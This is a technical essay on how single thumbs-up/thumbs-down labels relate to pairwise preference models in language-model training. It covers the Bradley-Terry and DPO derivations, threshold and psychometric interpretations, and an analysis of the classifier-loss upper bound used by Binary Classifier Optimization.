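# Thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback as a hidden comparison with an unobserved standard

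## Two kinds of feedback and the models built on them

Developers usually adjust a language model, which writes text in reply to prompts, by asking people to judge its responses and training it to produce more like the ones they judged well. Some of these judgements are choices between two responses, but many are only a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a single response. For example, a user might ask an assistant why a spreadsheet formula returns an error, get a correct reply of only seven words, and press thumbs-down. The service stores the prompt, the reply and the thumbs-down, but it has no record of what the user had hoped for, which may have been a corrected formula to paste in, an explanation like one a colleague gave last week, or nothing definite.

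The training loss, the number that training minimizes, can have the mathematical form of a comparison even if the user didn't compare the reply with anything. Methods for learning from single labels borrow from mathematics developed for recorded comparisons.

### Choices between two responses, verdicts on one

In a pairwise comparison, a person reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, take an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on many language models, in which the prompt asks who the president of South Africa is. Flan-T5-XXL, an older model from Google, answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions change and that the user should check a recent source. The annotator preferred GPT-4's answer. A developer learns from this record that one answer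 beat the other, but not whether the annotator found the caveat tiresome or whether a bare "Cyril Ramaphosa" would have beaten both. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook with the same main title, makes the general point that the chosen answer is often just better than the alternative on the screen, and that sometimes both are wrong.

A binary label is a thumbs-up (1) or thumbs-down (0) given to one response to one prompt. A collection of these labels is unpaired data, since a prompt may have no other labelled response. In an example from Hugging Face's *Dataset formats and types*, a documentation page for the training library TRL, a comparison record holds the prompt "The sky is", the chosen continuation "blue" and the rejected continuation "green". An unpaired record holds the prompt, one continuation and a true-or-false label.

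The main reason to collect thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback is that it costs less than comparisons. A comparison needs a second response and someone willing to read both, while a thumbs-up or thumbs-down takes one click on an answer the user has already read. Developers often buy comparisons from specialist vendors, and Lambert's example of a smaller contract costs about $500,000 for weekly deliveries over six weeks. Jung, Han and colleagues (2024) write in *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment* that ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all ask for thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and that services can collect such feedback much more easily than comparisons. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, call binary data more abundant, cheaper and faster to gather. Neither group supports these claims with counts, and both are proposing methods for binary labels, so they have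 some interest in the claims being true. Lambert, who is surveying the field, also lists positive-or-negative feedback on single responses among the most common techniques for deployed models. Services sometimes show two answers side by side, but in the ChatGPT example Lambert reproduces, the answers are so alike that a choice between them would carry little information.

A genuine binary label records a person's verdict on one response. A broken pair begins as a comparison between two responses, and a developer then labels the winner good and the loser bad. Ethayarajh and colleagues turned n comparisons into 2n labels this way. Hugging Face warns that both responses in a pair may be good or both bad, so a broken pair can attach a thumbs-down to a response the reader would have been happy with.

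### One logistic function, two losses

The usual model of comparisons is much older than language models. *On Monotonicity in AI Alignment* (2025) traces the line from Thurstone and Zermelo to Bradley and Terry, who all supposed that people have some underlying preference and report it with errors. The Bradley-Terry model gives every response y to a prompt x a reward r(x,y), a number that stands for how good the response is. The probability that one response beats another is then

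P(y₁ beats y₂ | x) = exp r(x,y₁) / [exp r(x,y₁) + exp r(x,y₂)] = σ( r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂) ).

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by exp r(x,y₁) gives the form on the right. If the rewards are equal, each response wins half the time. A response whose reward is higher by 1 wins 73% of comparisons, and one whose reward is higher by 3 wins 95%.

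Since nobody can observe r, developers train a reward model to estimate it. This is typically a language model with its last layer swapped for one that outputs a single number. For a comparison with winner y_w and loser y_l, the loss is

−log σ( r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l) ).

If the reward model already gives the winner a reward 3 higher than the loser's, the loss for that comparison is 0.05. If the winner's reward is 3 lower, the loss is 3.05, and training pushes the two rewards towards the order the annotator chose.

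Adding 100 to both rewards does not change this loss. Liu and colleagues explain that comparisons identify only differences between rewards. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) concludes that a single score has no probabilistic meaning and must be calibrated separately before it is used as a measure of confidence. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) likewise recommends testing a reward model on comparisons it has not seen, and not reading its raw score as an absolute utility. A reward of 4.2 therefore does not mean that a response is good, whereas a thumbs-up or thumbs-down appears to mean that a response is good or bad.

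Statisticians have long used logistic regression for yes-or-no outcomes. It computes a score from the features of a case, adds a constant (the intercept), and passes the result through σ to get the probability of a yes. Its loss is binary cross-entropy (BCE), which is minus the log of the probability the model gave to the label that occurred. A model that predicts a thumbs-up with probability 0.8 has a loss of 0.22 if the user presses thumbs-up and 1.61 if the user presses thumbs-down.

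To apply this to feedback, let the score be the reward and write the intercept as −τ:

P(thumbs-up | x,y) = σ( r(x,y) − τ ).

A thumbs-down has the remaining probability, and because 1 − σ(z) = σ(−z), that probability is σ(τ − r(x,y)). The losses then line up:

| What someone recorded | Loss |
|---|---|
| y_w chosen over y_l | −log σ( r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l) ) |
| Thumbs-up for y | −log σ( r(x,y) − τ ) |
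| Thumbs-down for y | −log σ( τ − r(x,y) ) |

All three are the negative log of a logistic function and differ only in its argument. For a comparison, the argument is one reward minus another, and for a binary label, it is the difference between one reward and a constant τ, the reward at which a judge is equally likely to give a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down.

Liu and colleagues point out that if the reward is a weighted sum of features, fitting the Bradley-Terry model amounts to logistic regression on the difference between the two responses' features. Any constant in the reward cancels when one response's reward is subtracted from the other's, so the regression has no intercept, whereas a regression on binary labels does.

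Developers already train some reward models with BCE. Lambert describes outcome reward models, which estimate whether a solution to, say, a mathematics problem ends in the right answer. Each solution gets its own label and doesn't need to be paired with another. The standard is a public answer key. The seven-word reply about the spreadsheet has no such key, so the developer has to fit or assume a value for τ.

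### From rewards to the DPO loss

A reward model only scores text. To get a language model that writes better text, developers have commonly used reinforcement learning: the model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. Write π(y|x) for the probability that the model gives to response y, and π_ref(y|x) for the probability under the reference model, a frozen copy from before this stage. Training then maximises

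average reward − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The second term is the KL divergence, the average of log(π/π_ref) over the responses the trained model writes. It measures how far the model has moved from the reference, and β sets the strength of the penalty for moving. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty: the reward model is accurate only on text like its training text, and without a penalty the language model may collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

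This objective has an exact solution, which takes a few steps to find. Dividing by −β turns the task into minimising the average of log(π/π_ref) − r/β. The reward can move inside the logarithm, which leaves π divided by π_ref · exp(r/β). That denominator is almost a probability distribution over responses, but it does not sum to one. Its sum is the partition function,

Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x,y)/β ),

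and dividing by Z(x) repairs it. The quantity to minimise is now the KL divergence between π and the repaired distribution, minus log Z(x), which π cannot affect. A KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the optimal policy ("policy" being the field's word for the model as a chooser of responses) is

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x,y)/β ) / Z(x).

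The formula is hard to use directly, because Z(x) is a sum over every text that the model could write. Rafailov and colleagues turned it round. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x,y) = β log[ π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ] + β log Z(x).

The first term on the right is the implicit reward. Anyone who holds the two models can compute it. The second term is still out of reach, but it depends on the prompt alone, so both responses in a comparison share it. When the Bradley-Terry model subtracts one reward from the other, β log Z(x) cancels. What remains is the loss of Direct Preference Optimization (DPO):

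−log σ( β log[ π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x) ] − β log[ π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x) ] ).

This loss lets a developer train the language model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model or sampling during training. Each step pushes the winner's probability up and the loser's down. The push is stronger when the implicit rewards rank the pair wrongly, and Rafailov and colleagues report that the language model could degenerate without this weighting.

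The DPO paper also proves that dropping Z(x) loses no generality. Call two reward functions equivalent if they differ only by some function of the prompt. Equivalent rewards predict the same comparisons and lead to the same optimal policy. Under mild assumptions, every family of equivalent rewards contains one that equals the implicit reward of some model, so DPO can work with that one alone.

### The partition function and the single label

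A binary label offers nothing to subtract. Ethayarajh and colleagues write out the identity for one response: under the optimal policy, the implicit reward equals the true reward minus β log Z(x). Putting this into the logistic model of a thumbs-up gives

P(thumbs-up | x,y) = σ( β log[ π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ] + β log Z(x) − τ ),

and the partition function is still there.

A small example shows how much this can matter. Suppose the spreadsheet question has only two possible replies, a terse one with reward 1 and a full one with reward 3. The reference model gives each a probability of one half, β is 1 and τ is 0. Then Z(x) is about 11.4 and its logarithm about 2.43. The optimal policy writes the terse reply 12% of the time and the full one 88% of the time, so the implicit rewards are −1.43 and 0.57. These differ by 2, as the true rewards do, so both sets give the full reply an 88% chance of winning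 a comparison. But the two sets give different predictions for single labels. With a true reward of 1, 73% of presses on the terse reply are thumbs-up, while someone using the implicit reward of −1.43 would predict 19%.

The level gets lost because probabilities sum to one. A model cannot make every response to a prompt more likely than it was under the reference model, so the implicit rewards for those responses cannot all be positive, even if users would give every response a thumbs-up.

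Jung and colleagues define the implicit reward without the log Z(x) term and say that the theory behind DPO permits this "without losing generality". That is right for DPO, but they also use the implicit reward as the score in a BCE loss. Adding a function of the prompt to the reward gives an equivalent reward with the same optimal policy, but it changes the predicted share of thumbs-up, which BCE fits. A method for single labels therefore needs something in place of β log Z(x) − τ. Binary Classifier Optimization (BCO), the method of Jung and colleagues, subtracts one number from every implicit reward, while Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), that of Ethayarajh and colleagues, subtracts a reference point. One number is an exact replacement only if β log Z(x) − τ is the same for every prompt, which the derivation does not guarantee.

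## A single label as a comparison with an unobserved standard

We can use the threshold model, in which the probability of a thumbs-up is σ(r − τ), to see what the number that BCO or KTO subtracts might correspond to in the person who pressed the button.

The user who got a seven-word reply about a spreadsheet may have compared it with a better answer they had in mind, or may only have considered whether it was good enough. Both judgments lead to this formula, even though they sound like different mental acts.

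### An imagined standard and a fixed cut-off

In 1927, the psychologist L. L. Thurstone supposed that a person's impression of each item contains some error and that the person prefers whichever of two items seems stronger at that moment (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023, *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*). Suppose the user compares the reply with an imagined one in this way. The reply seems to have quality r + e₁ and the imagined standard τ + e₀, where e₁ and e₀ are independent errors. The user presses thumbs-up if r + e₁ is larger than τ + e₀.

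How often that happens depends on the distribution of the errors. Thurstone used the normal distribution, which gives a curve close to the logistic one. The logistic curve comes out exactly if the errors follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell with a long right tail, in which an error falls below t with probability exp(−e^(−t)). The standard then seems worse than some level v with probability exp(−e^(τ−v)), and the density of the reply's apparent quality at v is e^(r−v) · exp(−e^(r−v)). Multiplying the two and integrating over every level v gives

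P(thumbs-up) = ∫ e^(r−v) · exp( −(e^r + e^τ) · e^(−v) ) dv = e^r / (e^r + e^τ) = σ(r − τ).

This is the Bradley-Terry formula with the standard in the place of the second response.

Hamilton and colleagues credit a psychological argument for the Gumbel distribution to Thompson and Singh (1967). If a sensation is the average of many small stimuli, its errors are roughly normal, but if it is the strongest of those stimuli, they are roughly Gumbel for many common kinds of stimulus. It is hard to say which better describes what happens when someone reads a paragraph, but the choice has little effect on the predictions, because the normal and logistic curves never differ by more than 0.01 after a change of unit.

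Now suppose the user imagines nothing and only has a cut-off. The reply seems to have quality r + e, with a single error e that follows the logistic distribution, so that e falls below t with probability σ(t). The user presses thumbs-up if r + e exceeds τ, and the probability of this is

1 − σ(τ − r) = σ(r − τ).

With r = 2 and τ = 1, a user with an imagined standard and a user with a fixed cut-off both press thumbs-up 73% of the time.

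The two calculations agree because the difference between two independent Gumbel errors has a logistic distribution. A single label reflects the total noise but not where it arose. All of the noise could come from the threshold, as with a judge who perceives every reply exactly but whose cut-off varies from day to day, or a crowd of perfectly consistent judges with different cut-offs. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, make a similar point about recorded comparisons. They derive the Bradley-Terry model from annotators who always pick the response they rate higher but whose ratings carry personal biases, and note that the same model follows if the scores are exact and the outcome of each comparison is random.

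So a thumbs-up cannot show whether the rater made a comparison. A million presses on the same reply would estimate the 73% very precisely, but all of these accounts predict 73%.

### What the labels determine

A reply with reward 2 and a threshold of 1 is exactly as likely to get a thumbs-up as a reply with reward 7 and a threshold of 6. Adding a constant to both r and τ changes no prediction, so the labels determine only the gap between them. The unit is also arbitrary, because doubling the rewards, the threshold and the noise together leaves every probability unchanged. The formula above fixes the unit by fixing the amount of noise.

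Fitting the Bradley-Terry model to comparisons raises a version of this problem. *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025) uses the model to place texts on a scale, such as the negativity of political advertisements, and handles the problem by choosing one item as a reference or requiring all the values to sum to zero. With binary labels, the simplest remedy is to set τ to 0, so that each reward is a distance from the threshold.

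This convention is harmless as long as there is one threshold. If thresholds can vary with the prompt, the constant can too. Suppose answers to medical questions get a thumbs-up 40% of the time and recipes 80%. A developer cannot tell from the labels alone whether the medical answers are worse or their readers are stricter.

The BCO loss has the same form, with the reward shift δ in place of τ. *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback* (2026) describes δ as a reference point that anchors the implicit reward. This description fits δ's role in the algebra, but any constant can anchor a scale, whether or not a judge has it in mind.

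There is also a way to read the fitted curve that involves no standard at all. Bayes' rule gives, for any judge whatever,

log [ P(up | x,y) / P(down | x,y) ] = log [ p(y | x, up) / p(y | x, down) ] + log [ P(up | x) / P(down | x) ].

The left-hand side is the log-odds of a thumbs-up, which the threshold model writes as r − τ. The first term on the right is the log of a density ratio, which measures how much more common this reply is among liked replies than among disliked ones. The second is the log of the prior odds, the ratio of thumbs-up to thumbs-down for the prompt. Suppose 40% of the labels for the spreadsheet question are thumbs-up, and terse replies make up 20% of the liked replies and 5% of the disliked ones. We can then calculate the log-odds for a terse reply without knowing what anyone had hoped for. They are log 4 + log(0.4/0.6), or 0.98, which is a 73% chance of a thumbs-up.

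A fitted threshold depends on both the judges' strictness and how the developer collected and filtered the data. If the developer discards half of the thumbs-down records at random, perhaps to balance the dataset, the prior odds double and the fitted log-odds of every reply rise by 0.69. Someone who read the intercept as −τ would wrongly conclude that users had become more lenient.

The density-ratio reading is an identity, so it can't be wrong. If the reward r can take any value for each reply, the threshold model can fit any share of thumbs-up strictly between 0 and 1. The idea of a standard can therefore be proved wrong only when the same r and τ must also fit some other observation.

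### Two labels from one judge

A second label is the easiest further observation to get. Suppose one judge labels two replies to the same prompt, under one threshold, with independent noise in the two labels. Write p₁ and p₂ for the chances of a thumbs-up. The judge approves only the first reply with probability p₁(1 − p₂) and only the second with probability p₂(1 − p₁). The odds that correspond to a probability σ(z) are e^z, so the ratio of these two probabilities is

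[ p₁/(1 − p₁) ] / [ p₂/(1 − p₂) ] = e^(r₁−τ) / e^(r₂−τ) = e^(r₁−r₂).

If exactly one of the two replies got a thumbs-up, the chance that it was the first is σ(r₁ − r₂). This is the Bradley-Terry probability, and it does not depend on τ, which cancels.

In an example constructed for this report, r₁ = 2 and r₂ = 0.5. A judge with τ = 1 approves the first reply 73% of the time and the second 38% of the time. A judge with τ = 3 approves them 27% and 8% of the time. The share of pairs with a split verdict falls from about 56% with the first judge to 30% with the stricter one, so a developer using the stricter judge needs almost twice as many pairs to get the same number of splits. But with either judge, the first reply gets the only thumbs-up in 81.8% of the split pairs.

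This is the strongest link between binary labels and the Bradley-Terry model, because it doesn't require an imagined standard. However, the two labels must share a threshold. If the judge reads the better reply in a strict mood, with τ = 3, and the worse one in a generous mood, with τ = 1, the log-odds drop from 1.5 to −0.5 and the better reply wins only 38% of the split pairs. The noise must also be the same size for both replies. If the curve is σ(a(r − τ)) and long replies have a smaller slope a than short ones, perhaps because people skim them, then τ stays in the formula, multiplied by the difference in slopes.

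Split pairs are easy to confuse with broken pairs, for which the judge made only one choice. Each label in a broken pair comes from a comparison with the other reply, so the standard changes from one pair to the next. Sun and colleagues train classifiers on broken pairs and interpret the output as the log-odds of winning a randomised comparison. No single threshold reproduces those odds exactly. If the opponents have rewards 0 and 4 equally often, a reply with reward 4 wins 74% of its comparisons, whereas a threshold at 2, halfway between the opponents' rewards, would predict 88%.

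Researchers in educational testing found the split-pair result long before anyone trained a language model. In the model of the Danish statistician Georg Rasch, a candidate passes a test with probability σ(ability − difficulty). For feedback, the reply is the candidate and the judge's threshold is the difficulty of the test. Hamilton and colleagues give two ways to derive Bradley and Terry's model from Rasch's. The first is the calculation above, in which two candidates sit the same test and the analyst keeps only the cases where exactly one passes. The second treats an opponent as a test whose difficulty equals the opponent's ability. Reading a thumbs-up as a hidden comparison reverses this second step by treating a difficulty as an opponent.

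Andrich (1978), in *Relationships Between the Thurstone and Rasch Approaches to Item Scaling*, worked out the connection for attitude surveys, in which people agree or disagree with statements. He assumed that respondents compare their own position with that of the statement. Thurstone had already remarked that a judge in a generous mood may see two specimens of handwriting as both better than usual, but he treated the mood as part of the error. Andrich gave the mood its own parameter and showed that it can be eliminated whether people choose between two items or answer about each separately. Choosing between the items removes the mood directly, which Andrich calls experimental elimination. With separate answers, the analyst removes it by conditioning on the person agreeing with exactly one of the two items, which he calls statistical elimination. The same cancellation lets analysts pool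 annotators who differ in strictness.

Andrich also discusses an experiment that collected both kinds of data. Wainer, Fairbank and Hough had people from four communities respond to descriptions of events that force changes in a person's life, and found 51 items that fitted Rasch's model and kept the same relative values in every community. Two groups of students then compared five of these items in pairs. Once the origin and unit were adjusted, the values from the comparisons matched those from the separate responses. This is encouraging but not a severe test, because the adjustment had two free numbers and only five items to fit. Adjusting the unit would also hide any difference in noise between answering about one item and choosing between two.

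Jansen (1984), in *Relationships between the Thurstone, Coombs, and Rasch approaches to item scaling*, objected that Andrich's equivalence depends on an unstated assumption about the population of respondents. He thought the assumption was restrictive, probably seldom true, and in conflict with the psychological account Andrich gave to support the equivalence. The algebra of split pairs still holds whenever its conditions do, but it cannot establish that a judge who saw both replies side by side would choose between them at the rate the split pairs give.

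### Criteria, outside options and expectations

Psychologists who study perception treat the threshold as a habit of answering. In a yes/no experiment, a listener hears a burst of noise that may contain a faint tone and says whether it did. Signal detection theory, which dates from the 1950s, assumes that the listener answers yes when their impression of the tone exceeds a criterion. If the experimenter pays more for correct yeses, the listener says yes more often whether or not the tone is there, although their hearing has not improved. In a forced-choice experiment, the listener hears two bursts and picks the one with the tone. A general readiness to say yes doesn't affect this choice, so the design largely removes the criterion, though a habit of picking the first burst can remain.

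Giving a thumbs-up or thumbs-down is a yes/no task, like saying whether a burst of noise contained a tone, while comparing two replies is a forced choice. In the hearing experiment, the experimenter knows which bursts contained a tone, so they can separate how well a listener hears from how readily the listener says yes. A developer doesn't know which replies were good, so they can't separate a rater's ability to judge quality from the rater's standard unless they include some replies whose quality they have checked independently.

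Economists treat the threshold as the value of something the person could have had instead. A shopper who looks at a phone can buy it or leave, and leaving is the outside option. If the phone is worth u, leaving is worth 0 and both values carry Gumbel errors, the shopper buys with probability e^u/(1 + e^u), which is σ(u). Setting the value of leaving to 0 is the same convention as setting τ to 0. The Stanford textbook *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* presents the Gumbel assumption as a claim about human cognition that may or may not hold. The analogy with feedback is imperfect. A shopper who leaves keeps the money, and an economist can see the effect of an alternative when a nearby shop cuts its prices and sales fall. A user who presses thumbs-down may get nothing in exchange, so the press alone gives no evidence that there was an alternative.

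Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, come closest to the hidden comparison. They study robots that learn what people want, and propose to treat almost any human reaction as a choice from a set of options, some of them never stated. Each option stands for something the robot could do, and the person picks an option with probability proportional to e^(βr), where β here measures how reliably the person picks the better one. When a person rewards or punishes a robot, reward stands for what the robot did and punishment for what the person expected it to do. The probability of reward is then

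exp(β · r_done) / [ exp(β · r_done) + exp(β · r_expected) ] = σ( β(r_done − r_expected) ).

When β is 1, this is the threshold model, with τ equal to the reward of the expected behaviour. The standard therefore has a definite content, unlike Rasch's difficulty or the listener's criterion. Jeon and colleagues chose this standard because experiments had found that people reward and punish relative to their expectations. They acknowledge that the robot may never have observed the expected behaviour.

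They also warn that a wrong guess about an unobserved set of options can lead the robot to infer the wrong reward. In the threshold model, for example, if a reply has reward 2 and users expected an answer with reward 3, then 27% of them press thumbs-up. A developer who assumes they expected an answer with reward 1 will conclude that the reply has reward 0, which is 2 less than its true reward.

A result in their appendix weakens the contrast between choosing and settling. They begin with Herbert Simon's idea that people accept an option above some satisfactory level instead of searching for the best. They model this as a person whose average reward falls short of the best by a fixed amount, and find that the distribution of choices that assumes nothing further follows the same exponential formula. Someone who is only looking for a good enough option can therefore produce choices that fit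 a model of noisy comparison.

### Observations that could separate the accounts

If the standard comes from memory or expectation, an experimenter should be able to move it by randomly assigning judges to read either excellent or poor answers first, then having everyone label the same replies. In the threshold model, a drop in thumbs-up after the excellent answers is a rise in τ. Robotics researchers have built learning algorithms on different assumptions about whether the standard moves, as *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021) describes. The TAMER algorithm assumes that feedback on an action doesn't depend on how the robot currently behaves. COACH treats feedback as the action's advantage, meaning how much better it is than the robot's current behaviour, so praise should fade as the robot improves. MacGlashan, Ho, Loftin and colleagues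 (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, found that the robot's current behaviour influences the feedback people give.

A shift of this kind would show that the threshold depends on experience, but not that the judge compares anything, because a judge with a plain cut-off could also raise it after reading good answers. The amount of noise is a better test of whether the judge compares. If part of the noise comes from a vague imagined standard, then showing the judge one concrete example and asking whether the reply is better should remove that part and make the curve steeper. With equal Gumbel errors in the reply and the standard, the standard deviation of the noise would fall from 1.81 to 1.28. If the judge has a fixed cut-off and all the noise comes from reading the reply, the example might move the curve but should not steepen it.

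Another experiment would have one judge label two replies separately and also choose between them. The table (own example) uses r₁ = 2, r₂ = 0.5 and τ = 1 again. In every row the judge approves the first reply 73% of the time and the second 38%, so single labels would not be enough to distinguish the rows.

| Where the noise arises | Pairs with a split verdict | First reply has the only thumbs-up, among split pairs | First reply chosen side by side |
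|---|---|---|---|
| In reading each reply; the cut-off is fixed | 56% | 82% | 73% |
| Equally in the reply and in a standard imagined afresh each time | 56% | 82% | 82% |
| Equally in the reply and in one imagined standard kept for both | 43% | 91% | 82% |
| Only in a cut-off that wanders but is the same for both replies | 35% | 100% | 100% |

The fixed cut-off and the freshly imagined standard differ only in the last column. When a judge with a fixed cut-off chooses between two replies, two logistic errors affect the choice, so it is noisier than one would predict from the split pairs. If the judge instead imagines a new standard each time, the second reply replaces the standard and the noise stays the same. A developer would need both separate labels and choices from the same judge to see this difference.

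Keeping one imagined standard for both replies is perhaps the most natural picture of a hidden comparison, and in that case the split-pair result no longer holds exactly. The noise in the standard enters both labels, so they are not independent. Ranking the two replies and the standard by apparent quality, the chance that the standard lands between a better first reply and a worse second one is

e^(r₁) / (e^(r₁) + e^τ + e^(r₂)) · e^τ / (e^τ + e^(r₂)),

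and τ does not cancel when this is compared with the chance of the reverse order. At τ = 3 the first reply has the only thumbs-up in 85% of split pairs, down from 91% at τ = 1.

This experiment would show how much the judge's threshold varies and whether it stays the same from one label to the next. It would not show whether the judge uses a varying cut-off or a noisy imagined standard, because the two are mathematically equivalent if their errors have the same distribution. The experimenter should leave some time between the separate labels and the choice, because a judge who has just given one reply a thumbs-up may pick it merely to be consistent.

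## The classifier loss as an upper bound on the DPO loss

Jung and colleagues base BCO on a theorem that, for a prompt with one good response and one bad one, the sum of the BCE losses for the two labels is always larger than the DPO loss for the same two responses. If training brings the BCE loss close to zero, the DPO loss must be close to zero too, even though nobody recorded a comparison. *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback* still cites this bound in 2026 as the reason that BCE training does not need preference pairs.

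The theorem is correct and has a short proof. But it doesn't imply that minimizing the classifier loss also minimizes the DPO loss, because an upper bound can have its minimum at a different point.

### The proof and the exact gap

Let r_w and r_l be the implicit rewards of the good and the bad response, and let δ be the reward shift. Define

a = r_w − δ and b = δ − r_l.

The shift cancels in the sum, so a + b = r_w − r_l. Since −log σ(z) = log(1 + e^(−z)), the two losses are

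BCE loss = log(1 + e^(−a)) + log(1 + e^(−b)),

DPO loss = log(1 + e^(−(a+b))).

A sum of logarithms is the logarithm of a product, and this product multiplies out to

(1 + e^(−a)) · (1 + e^(−b)) = 1 + e^(−a) + e^(−b) + e^(−(a+b)).

The DPO loss is the logarithm of 1 + e^(−(a+b)). The BCE loss has two more terms inside the logarithm, e^(−a) and e^(−b). Both are positive for any a and b, so the BCE loss is larger. Since this is true of every pair, it is also true of the average over pairs.

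Subtracting one loss from the other gives the exact gap:

BCE loss − DPO loss = log[ 1 + (e^(−a) + e^(−b)) / (1 + e^(−(a+b))) ].

Jung and colleagues call e^(−a) + e^(−b) the error term. They argue that the bound becomes tighter during training because r_w rises and r_l falls. But the formula for the gap divides the error term by another term and places it inside a logarithm, so the error term can be a poor guide to the gap. Suppose δ is halfway between two rewards that differ by 6. The error term is 0.10 if the good response has the higher reward and 40 if the bad response does. The gap is 0.095 in both cases, so a tight bound doesn't show that the model ranks the responses correctly.

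### A phantom response between the winner and the loser

The BCE loss for a pair is

−log σ(r_w − δ) − log σ(δ − r_l),

and both terms are Bradley-Terry losses. The term −log σ(r_w − δ) is the loss for a comparison in which the good response beat an opponent with reward δ. The term −log σ(δ − r_l) is the loss for a comparison in which the same opponent beat the bad response. The opponent is a phantom, since no text with reward δ needs to exist.

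DPO only requires the good response to have a higher reward than the bad one, while BCE also requires the phantom's reward to lie between the two. The table (own example) shows how much this extra requirement adds to the loss when the good response has reward 3 and the bad one has reward 1. The DPO loss for this pair is 0.127.

| Shift δ | Winner against phantom | Phantom against loser | BCE loss | Gap above DPO loss | Modelled chance of a split verdict |
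|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.049 | 1.313 | 1.362 | 1.235 | 29% |
| 1 | 0.127 | 0.693 | 0.820 | 0.693 | 50% |
| 2 | 0.313 | 0.313 | 0.627 | 0.500 | 61% |
| 10 | 7.001 | 0.000 | 7.001 | 6.874 | 0.1% |

At δ = 0, both responses score above the unobserved standard. The model ranks the pair correctly, but its classifier loss is large because it gives the bad response a 73% chance of a thumbs-up.

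The last column is the probability, according to the model, that exactly one of the two responses gets a thumbs-up. This probability explains the whole gap. The model gives the observed labels, thumbs-up for the winner and thumbs-down for the loser, a probability of σ(a)σ(b). It gives a split in either direction a probability of

S = σ(a)σ(b) + σ(−a)σ(−b).

By the split-pair result, the winner has the only thumbs-up in a share σ(r_w − r_l) of these splits. So σ(a)σ(b) = S · σ(r_w − r_l), and taking minus the logarithm of both sides gives

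BCE loss = DPO loss − log S.

This also proves the theorem, since S is less than 1. The −log S term penalises the model for giving a low probability to a split, whichever response it favours. With genuine labels that penalty is reasonable, because the judge could have approved both responses or neither, and how often that happens is evidence of where the threshold lies. In a broken pair, a split was certain because the developer wrote one good label and one bad label, but the BCE loss still rewards the model for predicting it.

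The phantom reading does not carry over to KTO, because KTO leaves out the logarithm. With equal weights, and with δ standing in for its reference point, KTO's loss for a pair is

[1 − σ(a)] + [1 − σ(b)].

The sum of the two bracketed terms cannot exceed 2, whereas the DPO loss has no upper limit, so the KTO loss cannot bound the DPO loss from above. It does bound the Bradley-Terry probability that the bad response beats the good one. That probability is 1 − σ(a + b), and σ(a + b) is larger than σ(a)σ(b), which is at least 1 minus that sum.

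Leaving out the logarithm also changes how training treats responses that the model scores badly. Jung and colleagues show that for a thumbs-up on a response with score s, measured from the shift, the gradient is proportional to σ(−s) in BCO and to σ(s)σ(−s) in KTO. At s = −5 these factors are 0.993 and 0.007, so KTO learns almost nothing from a liked response that the model considers very poor. Jung and colleagues recommend BCO to anyone who wants to treat all samples equitably, but BCO also gives nearly full weight to an accidental thumbs-up on a terrible answer.

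### Choosing the shift

For a single pair, the shift that makes the bound tightest is the midpoint of the two rewards. The proof uses the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means, which holds that the average of two positive numbers is at least the square root of their product:

(e^(−a) + e^(−b)) / 2 ≥ e^(−(a+b)/2).

The right-hand side depends only on r_w − r_l, so changing δ cannot lower it. The two sides are equal when a = b, which means

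δ = (r_w + r_l) / 2.

The denominator in the exact gap doesn't depend on δ either, so the midpoint minimises the gap as well as the error term. The midpoint also maximises the probability of a split verdict. With this shift, the gap is at most log 2 (about 0.693), which it reaches when the two responses have equal rewards.

Unpaired data has no pairs whose midpoints a developer could take. Jung and colleagues therefore define a single shift for the whole dataset,

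δ = ½ · (average implicit reward of thumbs-up responses + average implicit reward of thumbs-down responses),

and estimate it with an exponential moving average, a running average in which recent batches count most. Every prompt gets the same δ, so the bound is looser for a prompt whose rewards lie far from the average.

The proof for one pair does not show that this average is the best single shift for many pairs. To minimise the average error term, we would need

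δ = ½ · ( log avg[e^(r_l)] − log avg[e^(−r_w)] ),

which gives more weight to bad responses with unusually high rewards and good responses with unusually low ones. The two formulas agree if, for example, both sets of rewards are normally distributed with the same variance. If they are not, the simple average is a reasonable approximation but not the optimum.

The formula also limits how far we can interpret δ as a standard in a user's mind. Ordinary logistic regression fits its intercept to the labels, so the intercept reflects how often people press thumbs-up. BCO calculates δ from the model's implicit rewards to tighten a bound, so δ changes with the model even if the users stay the same. Jung and colleagues also average the loss separately over thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels and add the two averages. Randomly discarding half of the thumbs-down labels therefore changes neither δ nor the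 expected loss in BCO, though it would shift the intercept of an ordinary logistic regression.

### What the bound guarantees

The theorem holds for every δ, even if a new δ is drawn at random for each pair. With rewards of 3 and 1 and a shift of 100, for example, the BCE loss is 97, which is above the DPO loss of 0.127. The theorem therefore cannot be the reason to prefer one shift to another, although the size of the gap between the two losses can be.

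Being an upper bound on the DPO loss also doesn't make a loss worth minimising. For example, adding (r_w − 50)² to the DPO loss gives an upper bound, but minimising the sum would mostly push the good response's reward towards 50.

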